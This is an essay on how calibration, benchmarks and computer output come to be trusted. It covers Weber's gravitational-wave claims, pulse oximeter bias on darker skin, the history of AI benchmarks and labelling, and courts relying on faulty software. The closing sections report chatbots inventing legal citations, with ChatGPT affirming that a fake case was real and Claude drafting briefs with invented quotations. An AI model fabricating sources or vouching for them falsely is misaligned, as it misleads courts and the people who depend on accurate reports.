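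Franklin's other evidence didn't depend on artificial pulses. Weber had reported matching pulses in his data and another group's, believing the recordings were simultaneous, but they were four hours apart. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and would cross the Earth in a small fraction of a second, so no wave could have caused those matches. One can therefore conclude, without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, that Weber's procedure sometimes produced apparent signals from noise.

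Collins also heard a rumour from an unnamed physicist that Weber had tried twelve ways of defining a signal and twenty thresholds on the same data until a peak appeared. Franklin and Collins note that this was a widely held view and not an eyewitness account, so it is weak evidence against Weber. Physicists found it alarming because repeated tries make a chance peak more likely. Chance alone produces an excess of three standard deviations about once in 740 tries. With 12 × 20 = 240 tries, assuming for simplicity that they are independent, the probability of at least one such excess is 1 − (1 − 1/740)^240, or about 28%. A reader who saw only the best of the 240 results would think it a rare event.

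Franklin's reply succeeds against the strongest version of the regress, in which nobody can judge a detector without first knowing the answer. The artificial pulses showed that the critics' bars could register a disturbance of a given size, and the recordings four hours apart showed a fault in Weber's method. Both results hold whether or not gravitational waves exist. The reply doesn't show that calibration compelled Weber to give in. He was right that an electrical push is not a gravitational wave, and calibration always involves a step from the standard to the thing one wants to measure. But Weber needed a further hypothesis about the metal for this difference to matter, and he admitted that experiments had not tested the assumptions behind the usual estimate of sensitivity. That untested possibility was a reason to do another experiment, but a weak reason to prefer his result to everyone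 else's.

Much of Collins's account still holds. Physicists had to decide how many objections were enough, and a blunt letter may well have sped up their decision. Collins and Franklin insulted each other at first, but by 2016 they agreed that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component. They still disagreed about what some of the physicists had intended, and about method, since Collins worked largely from interviews and Franklin from published papers.

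### Users at a distance

Once a dispute like this ends, most people encounter its results as equipment. In *Thing Knowledge* (2004), the philosopher Davis Baird argued that instruments themselves carry knowledge, as well as helping people write it down. If the maker of the chemist's thermometer engraves a corrected scale on the glass, all later users benefit from his calibration in ice and steam without repeating it or knowing that he did it. They also inherit his mistakes and choices, and can't tell from the scale which is which.

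A user's confidence in an instrument depends partly on her distance from its production. Donald MacKenzie examined this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance. An inertial guidance system steers a missile by measuring its acceleration from inside, with no signal from the ground, and small errors in its instruments can add up to a large miss. MacKenzie found that doubt was lowest among people who were committed to the missiles and used them but were some distance from their production. The builders doubted more because they knew what had gone into the accuracy figures. Outsiders with no commitment to the programme also doubted more. He called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of doubt against distance dips in the middle.

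The trough is only a rough pattern, and Lahsen's climate modellers, who sometimes missed faults that users saw, do not fit it well. It still identifies a risk for anyone who relies on a certificate. Committed users have a reason to want the number they are given to be right, and they have little contact with the people who know its weaknesses.

MacKenzie also asked, in a passage that Loukissas (2006) discusses in *Reading Response*, whether someone who dug deep enough would reach "a solid foundation of technical fact". Even test flights did not directly measure how accurate a missile would be in a war. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. An engineer who applies the accuracy measured on one route to the other is assuming, like the chemist with her corrected thermometer,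 that the error will be the same where nobody has checked.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Hospitals make that assumption when they use a pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates how much of the haemoglobin in the arteries is carrying oxygen. The device shines red and infrared light through the finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from oxygen-poor blood, and the device converts the ratio into a percentage.

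A pulse oximeter converts a ratio of light into an oxygen level using a curve calibrated on people. To make the curve, a manufacturer lowers the oxygen that healthy volunteers breathe, draws blood from their arteries, and pairs each light ratio with the oxygen level that a laboratory machine measures in the blood. Somebody has to choose the volunteers, and the technology's early developers worked with groups that were not racially diverse. A nurse who reads 95% on the display can't tell from it who the volunteers were.

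Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models of oximeter that the National Health Service in England had given to covid patients to use at home. They studied 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units. Staff took readings from a patient's fingers and immediately drew arterial blood for comparison, which produced 11,018 pairs of measurements. The researchers measured skin tone with a handheld instrument, whereas earlier studies had often used ethnicity as a stand-in for it.

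All five devices gave higher readings on darker skin, by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. These differences matter because patients at home were told to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Martin and colleagues counted how often a device read above 94% when the true blood oxygen level was 92% or less, which would give someone who needed emergency care no reason to call a doctor. With the worst device, this happened in 62.2% of measurements at those low levels on patients with darker skin and 26.9% on patients with lighter skin. Across the five devices, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for darker skin as for lighter skin. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker, as expected when readings are too high.

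The patients were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home, who may differ in circulation and other ways. The comparison between skin tones is harder to dismiss because all five devices erred in the same direction.

The measure that manufacturers must meet hides most of this. It is called accuracy root mean square, or A_RMS. One takes the difference between each reading and the blood result, squares it, averages the squares over everyone in the test, and takes the square root. For a group of patients with the same true oxygen level,

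A_RMS² = bias² + scatter²

where bias is the average error and scatter is the standard deviation of the readings around their own average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true level is 92% and the scatter is 2 points. The readings average 92.5% on light skin and 93.5% on dark skin. A_RMS is then about 2.1 points for the first group and 2.5 for the second, and a limit of 3 points would pass both. If the scatter follows a bell curve, 23% of the readings on light skin will be above 94%, and 40% of those on dark skin. A small shift matters a great deal when many patients are close to the line at which somebody acts. Martin and colleagues concluded that neither A_RMS nor bias adequately reflected the differences in missed cases.

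The error can also affect other diagnoses. Sleep clinics often use an oximeter to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnoea is. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, in which oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow for Black participants than for white participants. A doctor who receives only the severity score may not think about the oximeter.

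Researchers first reported that pulse oximeters had trouble with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In February 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients and doctors that skin pigmentation, poor circulation, nail polish and other factors could make readings inaccurate. It held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and in January 2025 it proposed new tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft of non-binding guidance. Manufacturers would test each new device on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone. A_RMS would have to be below 3 points. The average error would have to differ between bands by less than 3.5 points at low oxygen levels, and by less than 1.5 points when the true level is above 85%.

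The draft also rules out using simulators to check an oximeter's oxygen readings. A simulator can feed the oximeter an artificial signal, but that signal may not reproduce everything that happens to light in a real finger. Weber had made a similar complaint about electrical pushes, but he had little evidence that the difference mattered. For oximeters, comparisons with arterial blood provide that evidence.

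The proposed tests would expose a device that does badly on dark skin, which a single average over all volunteers can hide. But they might still pass a device that misses many more cases in people with dark skin. The hypothetical device above misses 40% of cases in one group and 23% in the other, but its bias differs between the groups by only 1 point, so it would meet both limits at that oxygen level, given enough data to show it. A limit on missed cases at the thresholds doctors use would address this directly, though tests on healthy volunteers in a laboratory are a poor guide to how often a device misses cases in sick patients.

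An editorial published with the British study said that regulation must now catch up with the science (BMJ Group, *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones*, 2026). The FDA's page *Pulse Oximeters* advises people at home to watch their symptoms and not to rely on the device alone. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had put the final oximeter guidance among its second-tier priorities for the coming year, which it will publish if resources permit.

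## How AI research came to rely on shared test scores, 1986 to 2022

In the early 1980s, the officials who paid for much of American AI research had no objective way to check what they were getting. They worked for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which for decades had given a few leading scientists large grants with few conditions. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, base their account of this period on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. According to a history they cite, which DARPA itself commissioned, the programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, and the scientists kept a "code of silence" so as not to embarrass one another in front of them. The managers got their information from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

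Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most of the money soon went elsewhere. When DARPA returned to the subject in the mid-1980s, its managers had a small budget and wanted to see results. Teams transcribed recordings they had not heard before, and officials counted the words each team got right. The winner got the grant, but every team had to share its methods. Koch and Peterson credit this arrangement to Allen Sears, one of the DARPA managers, though other accounts credit his colleague Charles Wayne. It became known as the common task framework, and later as benchmarking.

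AI researchers had never agreed on what intelligence was, or on whether a machine should imitate the brain, the mind or formal logic. The new arrangement didn't require them to agree, because a team that relied on linguistics and a team that relied on statistics could each hand in a transcript for the same person to mark. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again".

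### The speech tests of 1987 and 1988

A fair comparison needed common data, because a laboratory that chose its own recordings might have chosen clearer speakers. The test recordings had to stay hidden until the test, or a team could adjust its system to those sentences. Everyone also had to count mistakes the same way.

DARPA's contractors discussed plans for such tests in the autumn of 1986, but they needed several rounds to meet all three conditions. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which chose the test sentences, described these rounds in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, a note on the tests of June 1988. In March 1987 BBN, a technology company, reported results on 100 recorded sentences from four speakers. About a month later Carnegie Mellon University reported results on a different 100 sentences, from ten speakers. BBN's system was speaker-dependent,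 meaning it was trained on recordings of the same people it would transcribe. Carnegie Mellon's sentences came from a set meant for systems that had to transcribe people whose recordings were not used in training.

Koch and Peterson describe the 1987 event as the first benchmarking competition, in which BBN's statistical model surprised everyone by narrowly beating Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system. Judging by Pallett's note, the recorded part was hardly a competition, since BBN had the easier task. The next year's result is better evidence. Koch and Peterson report that five more teams joined and that the statistical approach won decisively. By June 1988 the bureau was giving every site the same 300 sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers, and holding back other recordings for later tests. After noticing that eight of the 12 speakers also appeared in recordings that teams might otherwise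 have used for training, researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

The scoring took as much work as the recordings. The bureau's software lined up each transcript with the correct one and counted three kinds of mistake:

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose somebody says "show the ships in San Diego". The official word list treated San Diego as one word, SAN-DIEGO, so N is 5. BBN's system treated it as two. If the system returned SHOW SHIPS IN SAN DIEGO, the software would count one word left out, one wrong word and one extra word, for an error rate of 60%. With the official spelling, the only error would be the missing "the", for an error rate of 20%. The contractors therefore had to agree on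 one spelling for each word.

Other decisions were matters of judgment. The 1987 tests counted it as an error when a system wrote a homophone, a different word with the same sound. In 1988, systems that used no grammar got credit for homophones, on the grounds that they had no information for choosing between them, though a system that wrote "max" for "maximum" still lost a point. Pallett expected the homophone change to raise those systems' scores slightly. Anyone who compared the two years without knowing about the change would have taken the difference for progress.

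Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, tested the scoring method on artificial transcripts whose mistakes he already knew. Its estimates were close to the true figures for a good system. For a very bad one, it estimated that 0.16% of words were missing when the true figure was 26.9%, because it had matched missing words with random wrong ones. Its estimate of the share of words the system got right was much better, at 19.4% against a true 19.0%.

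### ImageNet and the public test set

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of the kind of benchmark that grew out of these tests: something to predict, a dataset divided into training and test examples, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. The practice spread quickly. David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online in what became the UCI machine learning repository, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous in the field.

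As the data became public, the test sets often did too. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that statisticians recommended locking test sets in a vault, whereas machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Sharing a test set can make the best score misleadingly high. If 100 teams have models that are each right 80% of the time, and they all use the same 1,000 public test examples, luck alone will give the best model a score of about 83%, assuming the models' mistakes are independent. Teams that adjust their models after seeing the scores can make the problem worse. The institute nevertheless concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

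The best-known success involved ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million pictures labelled with the objects in them. No university could afford to have experts label that many, so ImageNet's creators used Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Researchers could pay less than the minimum wage there, and have since expressed regret about this. An annual competition to classify the pictures ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's.

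Koch and Peterson write that AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network from 1989. The difference was size: the old network had 10,000 adjustable numbers and AlexNet had 60 million, which its makers could train because they used graphics cards. Results on other datasets also favored neural networks, so their rise did not depend on one contest. Still, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that three leading advocates of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, later called the contest the catalyst of the deep learning revolution.

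The episode is also the best argument for benchmarks. Neural networks were out of fashion in the early 2000s because they were slow and hard to train. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalled "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thought changing people's minds took a striking result on a test that everyone understood. The ImageNet competitors had an agreed sign of success, which the physicists who argued about Weber's gravitational waves had lacked, so a sceptic could not easily attribute a ten-point gap to the winners' enthusiasm.

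Shared tests also saved researchers work. A student could download the data, run her model and compare its score with those in a published table, without rebuilding every rival system. Someone else could repeat her test on the same examples. Because the test stayed the same from year to year, a funder who knew nothing about neural networks could see from a chart whether the error rate was falling.

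### Did the tests narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson accept most of this but argue that it harmed the field by narrowing its range of methods. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers worked on several kinds of method side by side, including decision trees, which a person can read, and support vector machines, which came with mathematical guarantees. After 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply. The number on the other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

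Koch and Peterson blame this partly on career incentives. If a paper has to beat the best published score to count as significant, the safest plan is to take the current best model and improve it a little. A researcher whose method explains its answers, or needs less electricity, gets no credit for that in a table of accuracies. Papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and show which method learns most from little data. Koch and Peterson found that tables of accuracy alone had largely replaced these curves.

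Benchmarks alone can't have caused this, though, because researchers had been competing on shared tests for 25 years by 2012, and many different methods flourished during that time. A benchmark result also rescued an unpopular method. Koch and Peterson's explanation is consistent with both facts. They argue that no method could pull far ahead while data and computing power were scarce, and that reviewers and theorists still cared about qualities other than scores. Once graphics cards and huge datasets were available, researchers could get a better score by building a larger network, and the big technology companies could build the largest. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a closely related paper, adds that deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge a model by anything except its score.

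Paper counts can't show whether the field lost much by neglecting other methods. Researchers may have neglected them because benchmarks gave them no reason to persist, or because the methods were worse at tasks people cared about. Koch and Peterson themselves treat AI's progress since 1987 as a serious challenge to the belief that science advances best when scientists choose their own questions.

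### How 20 disputed posts get one label each

The speech tests had a great advantage over many later benchmarks because the speakers read prepared sentences aloud, so the correct transcript existed before the recording. When researchers collect photographs or posts from the internet, somebody has to decide afterwards what the right answers are. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for the labels that a test or training set treats as correct.

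Suppose a team wants to test software that detects abusive posts. Two people read the same 100 posts, and each marks 50 of them as abusive. They agree on 80 posts, 40 of which both call abusive and 40 of which both call harmless. That sounds like good agreement, but two people who each marked half the posts at random would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

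p_e = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

So the two labellers achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. They still disagree about 20 posts, and the test needs one answer for each, so the team might ask a third person to decide or have the two labellers talk it over. Either way, the finished file has one label for each of the 100 posts, and a researcher who downloads it can't tell which 20 were disputed.

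How the team settles those posts can change the result. Suppose one model labels every post as the first labeller did, and another labels every post as the second did. If the third person sides with the first labeller on 12 of the disputed posts and with the second on 8, the models score 92% and 88%. The first model would be four points ahead on a leaderboard, but a different third person might have reversed the order, because the models differ only on posts that the labellers disagreed about.

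One might conclude that careful teams should collect several labels for every post. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports the opposite for one purpose. When annotators are unreliable and the aim is to compare models, it is best to collect a single label per item. A simple case shows why. If each label has a chance e of being wrong, and a model with true accuracy a makes its mistakes independently of the labellers' mistakes, its expected score is

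a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When e, the share of wrong labels, is 10%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model stays ahead. If the team pays for three labels per post and takes the majority, only 2.8% of labels will be wrong, and the gap between the models grows from 8 points to about 9.4. But for the same money the team can label only a third as many posts, which makes the random variation in the scores about 1.7 times as large and harms the comparison more than the wrong labels did.

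The calculation depends on the labellers' mistakes being random. If one labeller counts sarcasm as abuse and the other doesn't, their disagreements follow a pattern, and a model can learn it. The calculation also applies only to how the models rank. A website that wants to know how often the better model is right would see a score of 82% when the true figure is 90%.

### What papers said about their labellers

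A reader can allow for such problems only if the authors describe how they got their labels. Geiger and colleagues checked how often authors did so in papers about training software to classify tweets. They examined 164 papers, 29 from a database of published work and the rest sampled from 494 on a preprint server, where researchers post articles that may not have passed peer review. Five students read each paper independently and met every week to debate their answers, and at least two team members later reread every paper.

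In 74 of the papers, people created new labels. The team recorded what each paper said about who the labellers were, how many there were, what instructions and training they received, and whether more than one person labelled the same tweets.

Of the 74 papers, 18 gave no information about who had done the labelling. The team read the papers generously, taking "we labelled" to mean that the authors had done the work themselves and accepting any claim that the labellers were experts. Half the papers, 37, said more than one person had labelled at least some of the same items, and another 34 didn't say whether anyone had checked anyone else's labels. Of the 37, 26 reported a measure of agreement such as kappa, so only about a third of the 74 gave readers a figure from which to estimate how many labels were in dispute. None of the 11 papers that used online crowdworkers said what it had paid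 them.

The team's own work shows how hard labelling is, even for careful people. In the first round, all the labellers gave the same answer 67% of the time, and on the worst question only 38% of the time. After the team revised the instructions, these figures rose to 85% and 63%. The team settled the remaining disagreements through discussion, with the leader deciding if necessary. The study's numbers are therefore also based on settled labels, but readers can see from the published agreement rates how often the labellers had disagreed.

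The study covers one area of machine learning, and its authors warn against generalising from it. They could see only what the papers reported, and a team that left out its agreement figures may have calculated them but cut them to save space.

### What a developer needs to know

Even when a test's labels are good, its scores may not be useful to someone who plans to use the model. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish two reasons for evaluating a model. Researchers usually want to know whether one way of training models works better than another, while developers want to know what will happen when people use a particular model in a particular place.

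Hutchinson and colleagues at Google read 200 papers from leading conferences on language, computer vision and medical imaging held between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 included an evaluation of a model. In 175, the model was tested on examples of the same kind as the training examples. Only 53 included a harder test, such as training a model on texts about earthquakes and testing it on texts about floods. Thirty-one papers reported whether the differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave any error bars. Few reported results for separate groups of people.

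Most of the common measures also gave different kinds of mistakes equal weight. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive. One model misses 50 of the abusive posts and removes nothing harmless. Another catches all 100 but also removes 50 harmless posts. Both have an accuracy of 95%. A support group for bereaved parents might want the second model, while a political forum might prefer the first, but neither could tell the models apart by accuracy alone.

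Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that would let a developer reduce the question of how a model will affect people to a single number, P(ŷ′ = y′), the share of test examples on which the model's prediction matches the label. She assumes that only consequences matter, which leaves out how the workers who made the data were treated. She assumes that the model's surroundings can be reduced to a set of inputs and right answers, and that she can ignore the inputs when she looks at the results, so she never finds out whether the model does worse on one dialect than another. She also assumes that all benefits and harms can be added up on one scale and that every mistake is equally bad. Finally, she assumes that the test examples resemble the inputs the model will get in use. American engineers made the same kind of assumption when they applied accuracy figures from Pacific missile tests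 to a route over the Arctic.

An author who reports only accuracy may not believe any of the six assumptions. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on familiar data is reasonable for comparing training methods, and that even sophisticated evaluations rely on some of the assumptions. Their criticism applies most strongly when a developer uses a researcher's score to answer the developer's own question.

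Researchers have sometimes claimed that a score measures something much broader, such as progress in vision or in understanding language. Hutchinson and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues' argument that researchers use benchmark data unsystematically and out of context, which casts doubt on benchmarks as measures of general progress. The doubt concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The ImageNet competition tested whether a model could assign photographs to the right categories. Someone who concludes that the winner is better at seeing must assume that this task fairly represents what people do with their eyes, which also includes judging distances and reading faces. A higher score on the same photographs can't show whether that assumption is true.

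### Datasheets and model cards

By 2020, researchers had proposed several standard documents to preserve this kind of information. Geiger and colleagues name seven proposals, including a "nutrition label" and a "bill of materials". The best known are datasheets, which describe how people made a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model and its test results. In Latour's terms, these documents attach a negative modality to the data from the start, because they lead anyone who opens them back to how people produced the labels.

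Geiger and colleagues cite a finding that between 33% and 81% of papers on language processing, depending on the publication, did not name the language they studied. They also scored each of the 74 papers in their own sample by the share of relevant details it reported, and the average was 44%. Six papers reported none of the details and one reported all of them.

A standard form would prompt authors for the missing facts, but Geiger and colleagues did not want a checklist to become an end in itself. Some papers they read lacked details that were crucial to those studies but would have made no sense on a general form. They instead proposed asking whether a reader with enough money and similar labellers could repeat the labelling from the description.

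Pallett had provided much of this for speech in 1988. He listed each test speaker's sex, race, home region, year of birth and education, and his list shows that all 12 had university degrees. He also admitted taking each speaker's sentences in consecutive blocks, even though people tend to read more carefully at the start of a recording session, and accepted responsibility for this. His note later appeared on the same CD-ROM as the recordings, so anyone who had the test also had a description of its faults.

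## Courts and public bodies that acted on computer output, 1999 to 2026

When a court or a benefits office trusts incorrect computer output, people may go to prison or be billed for money they never owed. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Subpostmasters, who ran most of these branches, had to make up any shortfall shown in the accounts. The Post Office also itself prosecuted subpostmasters for stealing money or falsifying their accounts, using Horizon's figures as evidence.

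Horizon was ordinary software with no machine learning, and it had faults. One came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. If the screen froze while a user was recording a cash delivery, pressing Enter again could record the same delivery more than once. Four entries for one delivery of £8,000 would record £32,000, and the branch would appear to be £24,000 short. The fault depended on what the user did and in what order, so a test of ordinary transactions could easily miss it.

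Even rare faults can lead to many false accusations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month. A software fault causes a large false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and theft causes a large real one equally often. Each happens about 12 times a year. The accounts are free of the fault 99.99% of the time, yet half the subpostmasters with large shortfalls are innocent. Prosecutors look only at accounts with shortfalls, so the 50% matters far more to them than the 99.99%.

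### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made these shortfalls hard to contest. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping the requirement, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry. Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2020) quotes the commission's formula, which the commission made clear covered computers too: "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time".

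The presumption does little harm when the person accused can get evidence about the device. But a subpostmaster who doubted Horizon needed error logs that the Post Office and Fujitsu held, and had to know they existed. She could see only that the cash in the safe didn't match the figure on the screen, which the prosecution treated as a sign of theft.

In 2019, the High Court ruled in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, contained faults that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions based on Horizon data in April 2021, and an Act of May 2024 overturned around 900 more. The Post Office is still contesting appeals over its older Capture software, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. By May 2026, the Criminal Cases Review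 Commission had sent three Capture cases to the Court of Appeal and was reviewing about 30 more.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In September 2026 the document's web page was still labelled "closed call for evidence", which suggests that ministers had not yet published a response.

The Ministry of Justice's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains the reluctance to return to the old rule, section 69. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents, and it could take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device behind them worked. The ministry also blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that a new presumption would not stop people from misleading a court.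 The ministry is partly right, because section 69 was a weak safeguard. In one shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working. But the presumption made concealment easier, because prosecutors who didn't have to show that Horizon worked had less reason to look for its faults. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and reports that, in August 2025, the courts service was found to have covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to go missing.

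Knowing that the computer was working may not help a court much when the output comes from AI. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both section 69 and the presumption that a computer was in order are out of date, because the criminal justice system now uses models whose outputs are uncertain by design, including models for face matching and risk prediction, and generative AI that drafts witness statements. A chatbot that invents a football match may be working as its developer built it, so a court could correctly presume that the computer was in order and still wrongly accept that the match took place.

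### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, caused great harm without any malfunction. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the government's software compared those earnings with the annual income on their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

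Suppose someone has no income for 13 fortnights while she is on a benefit, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. The software averages her income:

(13 × 0 + 13 × 2,000) / 26 = 1,000

She now appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. On an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to

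600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 175

The software calculates that the government overpaid a woman by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,525 although she owes nothing.

The division is correct, and A$1,000 is her average fortnightly earnings for the year. But the average is a poor guide to any single fortnight unless she earned about the same in all of them, and people who move on and off benefits usually don't. The mistake was to treat the yearly average as what she earned in each of the 26 fortnights, and no test of whether the computer was working would have caught it.

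Officials had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, often by asking the employer for records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to provide the records herself, which might mean finding payslips several years old from a café that had since closed. If she could not produce them, the department used the average as her income.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for claiming one of these debts from Deanna Amato. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

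### A secret formula and a police lineup

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a car that had been used in a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to this when he sentenced him to six years in prison. The company behind the software treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not redo the calculation the way someone who knew the Robodebt rule and had her payslips could redo hers. He argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the software had weighed his answers.

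In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the software, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also ruled that a score may not determine a sentence, and that any report containing one must carry warnings. Among other things, the judge must be told that the formula is secret, that some studies had raised the question of whether the software rated too many minority offenders as high risk, and that the score rests on data about groups. If 60 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, a judge cannot tell from the score whether a particular defendant will.

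Loomis's complaint concerned secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity. Publishing the formula would have addressed it, but would not have shown whether the scores were accurate. Wisconsin could have checked that by comparing past scores with what people went on to do. One of the required warnings was that nobody had yet completed such a study for Wisconsin. A judge who reads this warning knows to be careful, but not whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court had trouble understanding COMPAS.

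People may also use a result without the warning that came with it. After a thief took several watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, police had software compare a still from the shop's video with photographs on file. The software returned an old driving licence picture of Robert Williams. The printed result carried a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed a security contractor a photo lineup that included this picture, and the contractor picked out Williams. Police arrested Williams, who was the wrong man, outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

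The contractor who picked Williams from the lineup had seen only the video of the theft, not the theft itself. The software had already matched Williams to the man in that video because they looked alike, so her choice added almost no evidence, though in a case file it could be mistaken for an eyewitness identification. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a face match followed by a lineup.

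### Cases that do not exist

Courts began receiving filings that cited invented law soon after chatbots became popular. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawsuit over an airline passenger's alleged knee injury, the passenger's lawyers cited six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT, and when he asked it whether one was real, the answer was yes. After the court demanded copies, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using AI for help but held them responsible for what they filed.

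In 2026 lawyers were still asking chatbots to check the chatbots' own work, which gives no independent confirmation that a citation is real. That May, a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a brief that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A law clerk had already caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct the errors, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

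The leading English decision is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent decisions in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools, the reverse of Hardwig's account of a layperson relying on an expert, and neither of them had evidence that the authorities were real.

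### An order from the court itself

Opposing lawyers usually check a brief for mistakes, but a judge's order takes effect whether or not anyone has checked it. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His order named parties who had nothing to do with the case, misquoted the law, and cited declarations by people who did not exist or had never taken part.

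The state's lawyers asked for an explanation two days later. Wingate replaced the order the next day without giving one. Reason's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) relays a report by Mississippi Today that the original vanished from the public docket and that the replacement had the same date. Anyone who looked up the case would have found a single order, dated 20 July, with no sign of an earlier one. The state's lawyers had to ask the court to restore the original to the record, and attached a copy.

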